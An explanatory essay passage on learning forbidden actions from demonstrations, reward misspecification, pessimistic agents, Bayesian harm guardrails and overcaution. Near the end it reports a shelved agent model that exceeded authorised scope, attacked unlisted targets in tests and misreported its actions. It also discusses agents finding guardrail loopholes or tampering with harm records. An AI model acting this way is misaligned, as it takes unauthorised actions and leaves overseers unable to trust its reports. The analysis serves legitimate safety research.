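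The second failure comes from assuming the wrong value of β. If the true value is 5 instead of 1, people would use the basement only about 5 times in 100,000 trips when the courtyard is closed and the basement is open. After twenty trips, the probability that c is forbidden should therefore still be 0.50. A robot that assumes β = 1 would calculate 0.93 after twenty trips and 0.99 after forty, so more data of the same kind make its error worse.

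### Options the demonstrator never considered

People can only decline options they are aware of. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper pack will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging.

The researchers simulated this kind of error in four 20 × 20 grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of options, and a robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from another. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative loss means the robot did better with the mistaken assumption.

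| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Effect on the robot's confidence | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | yes | usually too high | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | yes | usually too low | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and others | yes | usually too high | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | no | usually too low | 0.228 |
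| Some of the person's options and others | no | no clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few of its 24 cases, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. In such a case, every option open to the person is bad, and the person picks the least bad. The robot assumes that all the alternatives were better, so it infers that the person likes long routes through lava, when in fact the person dislikes them.

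Low confidence did not always protect the robot either. In another experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot's model of the person also included a route that avoided the lava and did not reach the goal. The robot was less confident than it should have been, but still lost 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming the person had many options. In constraint learning, this makes over-restriction more likely, because the robot may treat as forbidden every attractive option it wrongly thinks the person declined. Assuming too few has the opposite effect, because the robot then misses evidence of real prohibitions.

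Under the Boltzmann model, not knowing about a route has the same effect as being forbidden to use it, because both remove the route from Z(h), the sum over the options a person might have chosen. If none of the carriers know that the courtyard has a second door, they behave just as they would if a1 were forbidden. The robot can't tell the two explanations apart by watching these carriers, however many trips it sees.

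### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's car

In the forest example near the start, observing safe driving was not enough to distinguish the trees from the backward reachable tube, the states from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that inverse constraint learning recovers this tube instead of the failure set, which contains only the states where the crash has already happened.

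For example, a car driving towards a wall at speed v, with a maximum braking rate b, needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, and one that can brake at only 4 needs 50. The failure set is the wall in both cases, but at this speed the tube extends 25 metres from the wall for the first car and 50 for the second.

The proof shows why a learner ends up with the larger set, although both explain safe driving equally well:

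1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains an imitator to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible. The imitator therefore visits every state with some probability.
2. A classifier learns to separate the imitator's states from the expert's. The ideal score for a state s is log(ρ_I(s) / ρ_E(s)), where ρ_I(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the imitator and the expert visit it.
3. The expert never enters the tube, so every state in the tube has an infinite score.
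4. The expert also acts with some randomness and visits every state outside the tube occasionally, so all those states have finite scores.

The states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube. Step 4 is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because real drivers leave many safe states unvisited, and the formula gives those states infinite scores too. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks together cover more of the safe states. The proof also treats every entry into the tube as a crash, but the formal definition only requires that the worst possible disturbance would cause a crash, so a bold driver might cross part of the tube unharmed in light wind.

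To test the result, they simulated two cars avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 1. One could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. For each car, they learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, using the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. They then calculated the true tubes with a numerical solver. Each car's learned constraint looked similar to its tube, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, did not notice the difference.

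This is why a constraint learned from a sluggish car makes a nimble one too cautious. In a crowded place, the nimble car might find no permitted route.

Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint transferred from a moderately agile car to make a less agile one too cautious. This does not follow if the less agile car can do nothing that the other can't. It then can't escape from any state that the first car can't escape from, so it has to avoid those states anyway. In the example, the second car must start braking 50 metres from the wall, whether it has to avoid the wall or the first car's 25-metre tube.

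That transfer can still cause a crash if the second car only checks whether its next state is forbidden. When the car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it is outside the 25-metre tube but can no longer stop in time. A planner that looks far enough ahead and accounts for the car's own braking ability would avoid this.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several cars and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. If each constraint is learned perfectly, the combined constraint forbids the whole failure set and permits any state from which at least one of the cars could have escaped. But if even one constraint wrongly permits a state, the combined constraint permits it too. Qadri and colleagues also mention that the constraint could instead be described by features that do not depend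 on how the car moves.

A policy can violate a correctly learned constraint if the dynamics change. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that obeyed its constraints in training may easily break them in a real environment that behaves differently. If people never slip on the path beside c but the delivery robot does, the robot will sometimes land in c, however well it has learned the rule.

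*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), also by Xu and Liu, combines this problem with constraint inference. Its method trains the agent against an opponent whose interference represents the difference between the training and real environments, then adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations. Xu and Liu report that ignoring this difference makes inferred constraints much less reliable and can lead to unsafe movements. They also report that their method works in discrete and continuous environments. Yue and colleagues object that it covers only a limited range of changes, which the designer has to define in advance.

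For reward learning, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* proves a bound on performance loss that depends on how much the expert's and learner's dynamics differ. Such a bound would not be enough for a hard constraint, because a policy can lose very little reward on average and still violate the constraint. Errors in a learned dynamics model can also lead to wrong inferences in Counterfactual KKT, which uses such a model to predict the options the expert did not take.

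### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

A learner may be able to detect that none of its hypotheses explain the behaviour it observes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this for objectives instead of constraints. A robot arm carrying a cup represented a person's wishes as weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It modelled people as Boltzmann-rational, but inferred the rationality parameter β together with the weights. If a person's behaviour looks random under every setting of the weights, the robot infers a low β for all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing.

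Three demonstrations illustrate this. The robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β from a simulated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. It inferred the right weights and a lower β from a person's less precise demonstration of the same behaviour. The third demonstration, also simulated, kept the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

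Inferring β also helped when people corrected the arm by pushing it. With a fixed β, the robot misread pushes meant to keep a mug upright as corrections to the mug's distance from the table, and its movements began to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues estimated β from how efficiently a push changed the features in the robot's model. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a mug, so it led to a low β, and the robot learned little from it. In other settings, a low β could prompt the robot to stop and ask.

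Constraint learners can't use a low β in quite the same way, because inferring that people behave randomly makes them more restrictive. For constraints, β = 0 means that people choose at random among the permitted routes, so hypotheses that permit fewer routes still fit better. Three corridor trips would then raise the probability that the basement cell is forbidden from 0.50 to 0.88. A robot learning objectives would instead return to its prior at β = 0, because every set of weights would explain the data equally well.

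A check of this kind would also miss the wet courtyard. A hypothesis that closes both the courtyard and the basement predicts the corridor with certainty on every trip, while the true hypothesis, with β = 1, predicts it on only 67 per cent of trips. After three corridor trips, the false hypothesis fits better than the true one, and the robot has no reason to suspect an error. A flexible constraint class can explain almost anything missing from the demonstrations as forbidden. The error shows only when something happens that the class rules out, as when the robot arm in the planning experiments hit a box and had to add a second obstacle to its model.

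Inferring β would help with the second failure. If the robot began with equal probabilities for β = 1 and β = 5, twenty corridor trips would raise its probability that c is forbidden to 0.65 instead of 0.93. The improvement depends on including a candidate value near the true β.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise if one of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour fairly well. This mistake becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows. They suggest collecting more varied input, since each demonstration may fit some hypothesis even though no single hypothesis fits them all.

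### Larger classes, weaker evidence and ensembles

A designer who suspects that the hypothesis class omits the truth can enlarge it. For example, the robot could allow a probability of 1 in 5 that the carriers don't know about the courtyard route. The probability that the courtyard is fully permitted would then level off at about 0.06 instead of falling towards zero, however many corridor trips the robot watched. That figure depends on the initial 1 in 5, because the trips provide no evidence about what people know. The larger class makes the robot less overconfident, but a cautious planner will still refuse to use the courtyard. Bobu and colleagues add that even a complex class may omit something, and that a learner that keeps revising its class may overfit to the latest observations.

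Tempering makes the learner less confident without adding hypotheses. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ P(D | h)^η × P(h)

Tempering with η = 0.1 makes twenty trips count as two. This suits repetitive data, such as twenty trips by one person with a fixed habit. In the delivery example with β = 1, tempering lowers the probability that c is forbidden from 0.93 to 0.56. But the probability that the courtyard is fully permitted is still only 0.005, because a wrong value for the courtyard biases the inference from every trip in the same direction. With a uniform prior, tempering also doesn't change how the hypotheses rank, and a hypothesis with zero likelihood still has zero probability. The demonstrations alone do not show which η is right.

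An ensemble is a set of models that a learner trains separately and compares. Disagreement between them is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence if they all rely on the same assumptions. Ten constraint networks trained on the assumption that the courtyard is worth 10 could all classify it as forbidden for the same mistaken reason. The dropout networks that Xu and Liu used to measure epistemic uncertainty also have this weakness because they share a reward and a simulator.

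Varying the assumptions themselves is more informative. This table shows what the delivery robot would conclude from twenty corridor trips under four combinations:

| Assumed value of the courtyard | Assumed β | c forbidden | Courtyard fully permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.93 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | practically 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.0007 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The robot treats an open courtyard as a real possibility only in the last row. If people slightly prefer the corridor but often choose at random, they should have crossed an open courtyard several times in twenty trips. If they choose reliably, the trips provide almost no evidence about the courtyard, and the probability stays close to its initial 0.25. Correcting only one of the two assumptions would leave the robot almost certain that the courtyard is closed. An ensemble like this still can't reveal an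 error in an assumption that its designer didn't think to vary.

### Tests on held-out tasks

A learner can also test its constraint on tasks it did not learn from. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) designs both its method and its evaluation around this. The method infers an overall reward that explains the demonstrations, without assuming a known task reward, then splits it into a task reward and a remainder. The task reward has to explain as much of the expert's behaviour as it can using features chosen by the designer. The remainder becomes the constraint, which the robot combines with a new task reward in a new situation.

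One task was to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. In simulation, the method learned from 32 demonstrations with one object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. The start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations in half of the environments and were random in the rest. Across their simulated tasks, they report success rates up to 72 per cent higher than the next best method's in new situations. They also demonstrated tray-carrying and wall-following on a real robot arm.

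The method could still make the courtyard mistake. If the designer's features include distance but not rain, people's dislike of the wet courtyard ends up in the remainder. The robot then treats that dislike as a constraint and keeps avoiding the courtyard on dry days. A test on new objects or new starting points would reveal the mistake only if some tasks had a good route through the courtyard.

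Measuring violations in a new task normally requires knowing the true constraint, as researchers do in simulation. A robot in a real building can instead predict what people will do in the new task and then watch them. After twenty corridor trips, a robot that assumes β = 1 would expect people to take the storeroom route through c only about 6 per cent of the time, even though it is worth 2 more than the next best route. If c is permitted and people choose with β = 5, they will almost always take it. A single delivery through c would cast doubt on the robot's model and prove that c is permitted, without the robot entering c.

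Testing a learned constraint on new tasks can't reveal an error that affects the old and new tasks alike. Carriers who don't know about the courtyard's second door won't use that route on any errand, and new tasks in the same car won't reveal that a constraint depends on the car's brakes. Finding the first error requires different demonstrators, while the second requires a different vehicle. Anwar and colleagues tested for the second kind of error by transferring a constraint to a robot with a different body, but most evaluations keep the same robot.

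## Caution about what is forbidden as a strategy for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its principals, the people it acts for, actually want. A general-purpose system could break rules that nobody thought to write down, in situations its designers never imagined. Some researchers therefore propose that AI systems in general, like the robots in earlier sections, should avoid whatever might be forbidden, or ask, when they are unsure what their principals forbid.

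Besides safe demonstrations, the evidence about what is forbidden can be a reward function that someone wrote, a mentor's decisions, or records of past harm. In each case, the system keeps the explanations that are still plausible, judges each plan by the explanations under which it turns out worst, and falls back on something safer if no plan is good enough.

### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot and checks that it works in a training environment. The robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function has no sensible value for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

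Inverse Reward Design (IRD) treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum w · φ of features, such as the number of steps on grass. It also assumes that the designer is Boltzmann-rational, so a proxy is more likely to be chosen the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows the proxy there. Then

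P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero under every proxy. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. The delivery robot likewise learns nothing about the basement cell c when people always take the best permitted route.

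Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums over a limited sample of proxies. The other infers the reward as if the robot had watched a person give β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

The robot then draws several sets of weights from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across them. Suppose a short cut across one lava cell saves 2 points, and the sampled lava weights are −5, 0 and 5. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. The cautious robot goes round, because in the worst case the short cut leaves it 3 points worse off.

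Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the robot compares plans with staying where it is, it moves only when a plan beats staying under all the sampled weights. If it compares plans with typical behaviour in training, it tries to repeat that behaviour when in doubt. In a preliminary comparison, the training reference worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being similar, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

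### Lava in the test map

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise each type of terrain, including lava, but had no evidence about the lava's value. In another version, two sensors agreed about everything in training, but in the test lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The designer could have meant the reward to depend on either sensor, so the cautious robot preferred places that both identified as the target. IRD reliably reduced both kinds of mistake compared with a robot that took the proxy reward literally.

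The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. When the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, IRD again kept the robot away from lava. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

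IRD would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with two forms of cautious planning. One uses the worst sampled reward, and the other uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

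The variance penalty can make the robot reject a plan that is better under every hypothesis. Suppose one plan is worth 5 or 15 with equal probability, and another is certainly worth 4. The uncertain plan has an average of 10 and a variance of 25. With a multiplier of 0.3, it scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the robot takes the plan worth 4. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would compare 5 with 4 and correctly choose the uncertain plan.

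### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

IRD is uncertain about rewards but assumes that the robot knows how its actions affect the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop that assumption. They define an idealised agent, with no limit on its computing power, that can hand any decision to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent works as follows:

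1. Start with a countable collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. Give each model a positive prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule.
2. Take the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a share β of the posterior. (This β is unrelated to anyone's rationality.)
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models. That reward is the pessimistic value.
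4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from the posterior. If the mentor would earn more than the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, let the mentor choose the next action.
5. Also let the mentor choose if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

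1 − (1 − β) / p

where p is the prior probability of a particular "doomsday" model. This model matches the true world exactly until E happens, and after that it predicts a reward of 0 for ever. Until E happens, the doomsday model and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doomsday model is therefore always among those the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor.

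Nobody has to describe E to the agent or recognise E when it happens. The results do rest on several assumptions:

- The true world is in the agent's collection of models.
- The collection contains every model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and these limits leave room to check whether E has happened.
- True rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.
- For a catastrophe to be unlikely altogether, the mentor must not cause it either.

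The required β can be extreme. If p is one in a million and the designer wants 99 per cent confidence, the agent may ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor first can make the true model much more probable, but this helps only up to a point, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities stays fixed. If the doomsday model starts a million times less probable than the true one, p can never rise above one in a million.

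The theorem also does not distinguish bad events from good ones. The first delivery to a new office and the first delivery that sets off the fire alarm are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor. If the prior favours short programs, p is smaller for events that take a longer program to detect, and the agent is less well protected against those events.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions worth 1 and 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, so it does not merely imitate. These results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how many questions the agent asks first. Guarantees of that kind are impossible in fully general environments,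 where a single early mistake may be irreversible.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A cautious system can also check another agent's plans. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that rejects any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. Harm here means breaking a safety rule that may be unknown. The developers don't have to write the rule down, but they need data about it.

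Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a theory of the world, and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members may outweigh the one who is right. The highest estimate is never below the right one, but it may come from the least credible member. They therefore take each theory's posterior probability into account.

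For a given action, let h(τ) be the probability of harm under theory τ, and let P(τ) be the theory's posterior probability. The simpler of their two bounds uses the theory τ̃ for which P(τ) × h(τ) is largest. If τ* is the true theory, then by definition

P(τ*) h(τ*) ≤ P(τ̃) h(τ̃)

With enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(τ*) ≥ P(τ̃). The inequality can then hold only if h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), which means the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof shows that some number of observations is enough, but it doesn't give that number. It also requires all the theories to make different predictions. The theories in the delivery example don't, because people behave the same way whether a1, a2 or both are forbidden.

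The other bound does not need these conditions. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true risk, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This holds because, although unlucky data can lower the true theory's posterior, the probability that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.

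For the delivery robot, with eight equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. After three corridor trips, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the two hypotheses that leave the courtyard open posteriors of about 0.0003 each, so the guardrail drops them and keeps the other six. Some of these six forbid a1 and some forbid c, so the highest harm estimate for each path is 1, and the robot waits.

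Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. The reward is the number of those features the action has, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the game, so the most attractive actions are also the most dangerous. Each of the 10,000 games lasted up to 25 steps.

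With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed similarly to a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over the posterior.

The guarantee applies only at the restrictive end of this range. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. For 95 per cent confidence, α must therefore be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. For large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that caused an explosion half the time.

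The threshold matters even when the risk estimates are perfect. A guardrail with access to the hidden list still allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted a risk of up to 10 per cent per action. Over 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent.

Data about harm can also fit more than one theory of what they measure. Under one theory, an outcome is harmful if harm occurs, and under another, it is harmful if someone records harm. The two fit equally well as long as the records are accurate, but an agent that acted on the second could avoid harm, as that theory defines it, by tampering with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can reject even the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

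### From a bound to a predictor

No one can list every theory of the world, so a practical guardrail has to estimate the posterior over these theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would train neural networks to generate theories and use them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own.

The networks can be wrong about the details of a theory they have found. The paper calls this computational uncertainty, because more computation can reduce it without new data. The proposed remedy is to estimate how far off each probability might be and apply a stricter threshold. If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of harm, and the network's estimate is 0.6 per cent with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, the guardrail should reject the action.

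The networks can also miss a good theory, and no interval will show that it is missing. The paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed, so that it would at least not overlook a known one.

A guardrail could fail in a worse way if its predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way, so that a series of approved actions added up to a disaster. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the right training makes this unlikely. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. The data also record most texts as claims somebody made, so the predictor has to work out separately whether each claim is true.

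Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors that fit the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

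The theorem does not give values for R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious disaster would require consistent underestimates across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such predictors. Both are plausibility arguments, and nobody has measured either quantity for a working system. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. Its most important limitation is that it measures danger by the posterior. If the data are too sparse for the posterior to give a hazard much probability, a predictor that reports the posterior accurately can still approve a harmful action.

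### Needless refusals and harmful inaction

A system that avoids everything that might be forbidden may be too cautious to be useful. The delivery robot waits, the IRD robot ignores the gold, and the strictest guardrail in the game allows almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, noting that a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

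Some needless refusals may be unavoidable in principle. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so any program that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

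This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem rules out only a general guarantee of perfection, and a guard could still be very good. A guard that wrongly blocks one permitted text in a billion also blocks infinitely many, and the paper notes that the theorem does not show how often errors occur in practice. If texts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a long enough list could classify them all, although nobody could write it.

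When a system is criticized as too timid, the usual reply is that it should ask a person what is allowed. Asking recovers much of the value lost to caution when a few questions are enough, as they are for the delivery robot. It works less well for an agent that faces new situations all day. If each of 500 daily tasks involves one doubtful step, someone has to answer 500 questions a day and may soon approve everything without reading it.

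A more serious problem is that refusing can itself cause harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that a guardrail can create risk through what it excludes, even if it blocks every unsafe output. The delivery example assumed that waiting was harmless. Suppose instead that the parcel contains urgent medicine and waiting scores −12. In the original example, with the six hypotheses equally likely, a robot that weighs expected penalties stopped moving once the penalty for a violation, L, exceeded 14. Now it stops only when L exceeds 38, because the basement path's score of 7 − L/2 is then below −12.

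The predictor proposed in 2026 accounts for this by comparing the risk of harm from giving each answer with the risk from withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If giving an answer leads to harm with probability 0.05 and withholding it leads to harm with probability 0.10, the difference is about −0.75, so the guardrail releases the answer. A guardrail that rejected every answer with a risk above 1 per cent would have withheld it, even though withholding it is more dangerous.

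The comparison helps only if the system can predict what will happen if it stays silent, and if its definition of harm includes the harm of not helping. Cohen and Hutter avoid this difficulty by having the system hand the decision to a mentor, which works if the mentor is available in time and knows what to do.

### Omitted dangers and limited computation

All these methods assume that the truth, or something close to it, is among the hypotheses. As the previous section showed, a learner can become confident in a false hypothesis when the true one is missing. In the IRD maps, the assumption would fail if the robot sensed only the terrain's red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of three colour values probably can't represent what the designer wants. If none of the hypotheses includes a danger, planning for the worst case among them won't account for it.

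Cohen and Hutter respond by using an enormous collection of models, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. This makes the assumption very mild but the agent impossible to run. It also tends to make the agent more cautious, just as spare boxes shrank the guaranteed-safe set earlier. With a smaller collection, the model that predicts best overall may be wrong about harm. For example, a model that predicts ordinary days perfectly but omits one rare kind of accident may fit almost as well as the truth.

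Approximation creates a further problem when the agent proposing actions is trying hard to succeed. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand. It will probably stop an agent that proposes a single harmful action by accident, but an agent that tries up to a thousand different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting one approved, if the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues leave open the question of how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find such loopholes.

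### Pressure to relax the limits

Competition can weaken even a workable form of caution. Users notice at once when a system refuses or keeps asking, but they rarely see the accidents its caution prevented. A developer whose system is more careful than its rivals' may therefore lose customers, and can win them back by raising the accepted risk a little. None of the theorems prevents this, because the developer chooses β, α and the harm threshold.

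Developers do sometimes choose caution despite its drawbacks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The article calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

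One such decision shows that a company can choose caution despite competition, but not how often companies do. A company acting alone also bears all the losses from a delay. Rai notes that earlier that month, the chief executives of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had called for slower development. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each would lose less by being cautious.

### Language-model agents and authorised scope

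GPT-6.1 Astra is a language-model agent, a system that carries out tasks by writing text, running programs and using online services. Such an agent usually learns its limits from rules stated in ordinary language, such as a list of the computers it may access. The methods above instead compute how likely it is that an action is forbidden when no rule settles the matter. An agent can be good at following stated rules and bad at estimating this likelihood, or the reverse.

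The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, kept to stated rules, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results. The institute counted how often agents working on simulated cybersecurity tasks carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on.

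| Model | Runs with a completed unauthorised attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (fewer tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some tests, the model attacked unlisted targets even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed as in scope. This rule is the cautious default for undemonstrated states, written as an instruction. It leaves no uncertainty about whether an unlisted target is allowed, so a better estimate of what the user might forbid would not have helped.

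The model's recorded reasoning also supports this. The model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An agent that breaks a rule because it expects no harm is treating the rule as a penalty that a good enough reason can outweigh, while one that relies on the absence of an explicit ban has replaced the cautious default with the permissive one.

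The figures do not show how often the model would behave this way in normal use. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. The figures also do not measure excessive caution, so a model that refused every task would have scored 0 per cent, the best possible score.

OpenAI appears to have run into both errors at once. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the shelved model was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which the company calls "model laziness", but more likely to continue without permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards finished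 tasks could plausibly cause both changes, since an agent that stops to ask has not finished, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause.

Computed uncertainty would matter most in situations the instructions don't cover. Suppose an agent repairing a website finds that it has to restart a server nobody mentioned. It estimates a 2 per cent chance that this is forbidden, and a forbidden restart would lose the company 1,000 minutes of work. The expected loss from going ahead is then 20 minutes, so a question that takes 2 minutes is worth asking. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be 1 minute and the agent should restart the server without asking. An instruction to "ask when unsure" leaves the agent to decide how unsure it must be before asking, and a poorly calibrated agent will get this wrong.

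Asking also depends on the agent describing its situation truthfully. A user who hears that the agent "restarted a service" cannot object to the changes it made to three other machines. The inaccurate reports from GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore as much of a problem for this strategy as its unauthorised actions. A mentor can correct only what the agent discloses, and a guardrail that learns from records of harm will learn incorrectly if the agent writes those records and omits the harm.
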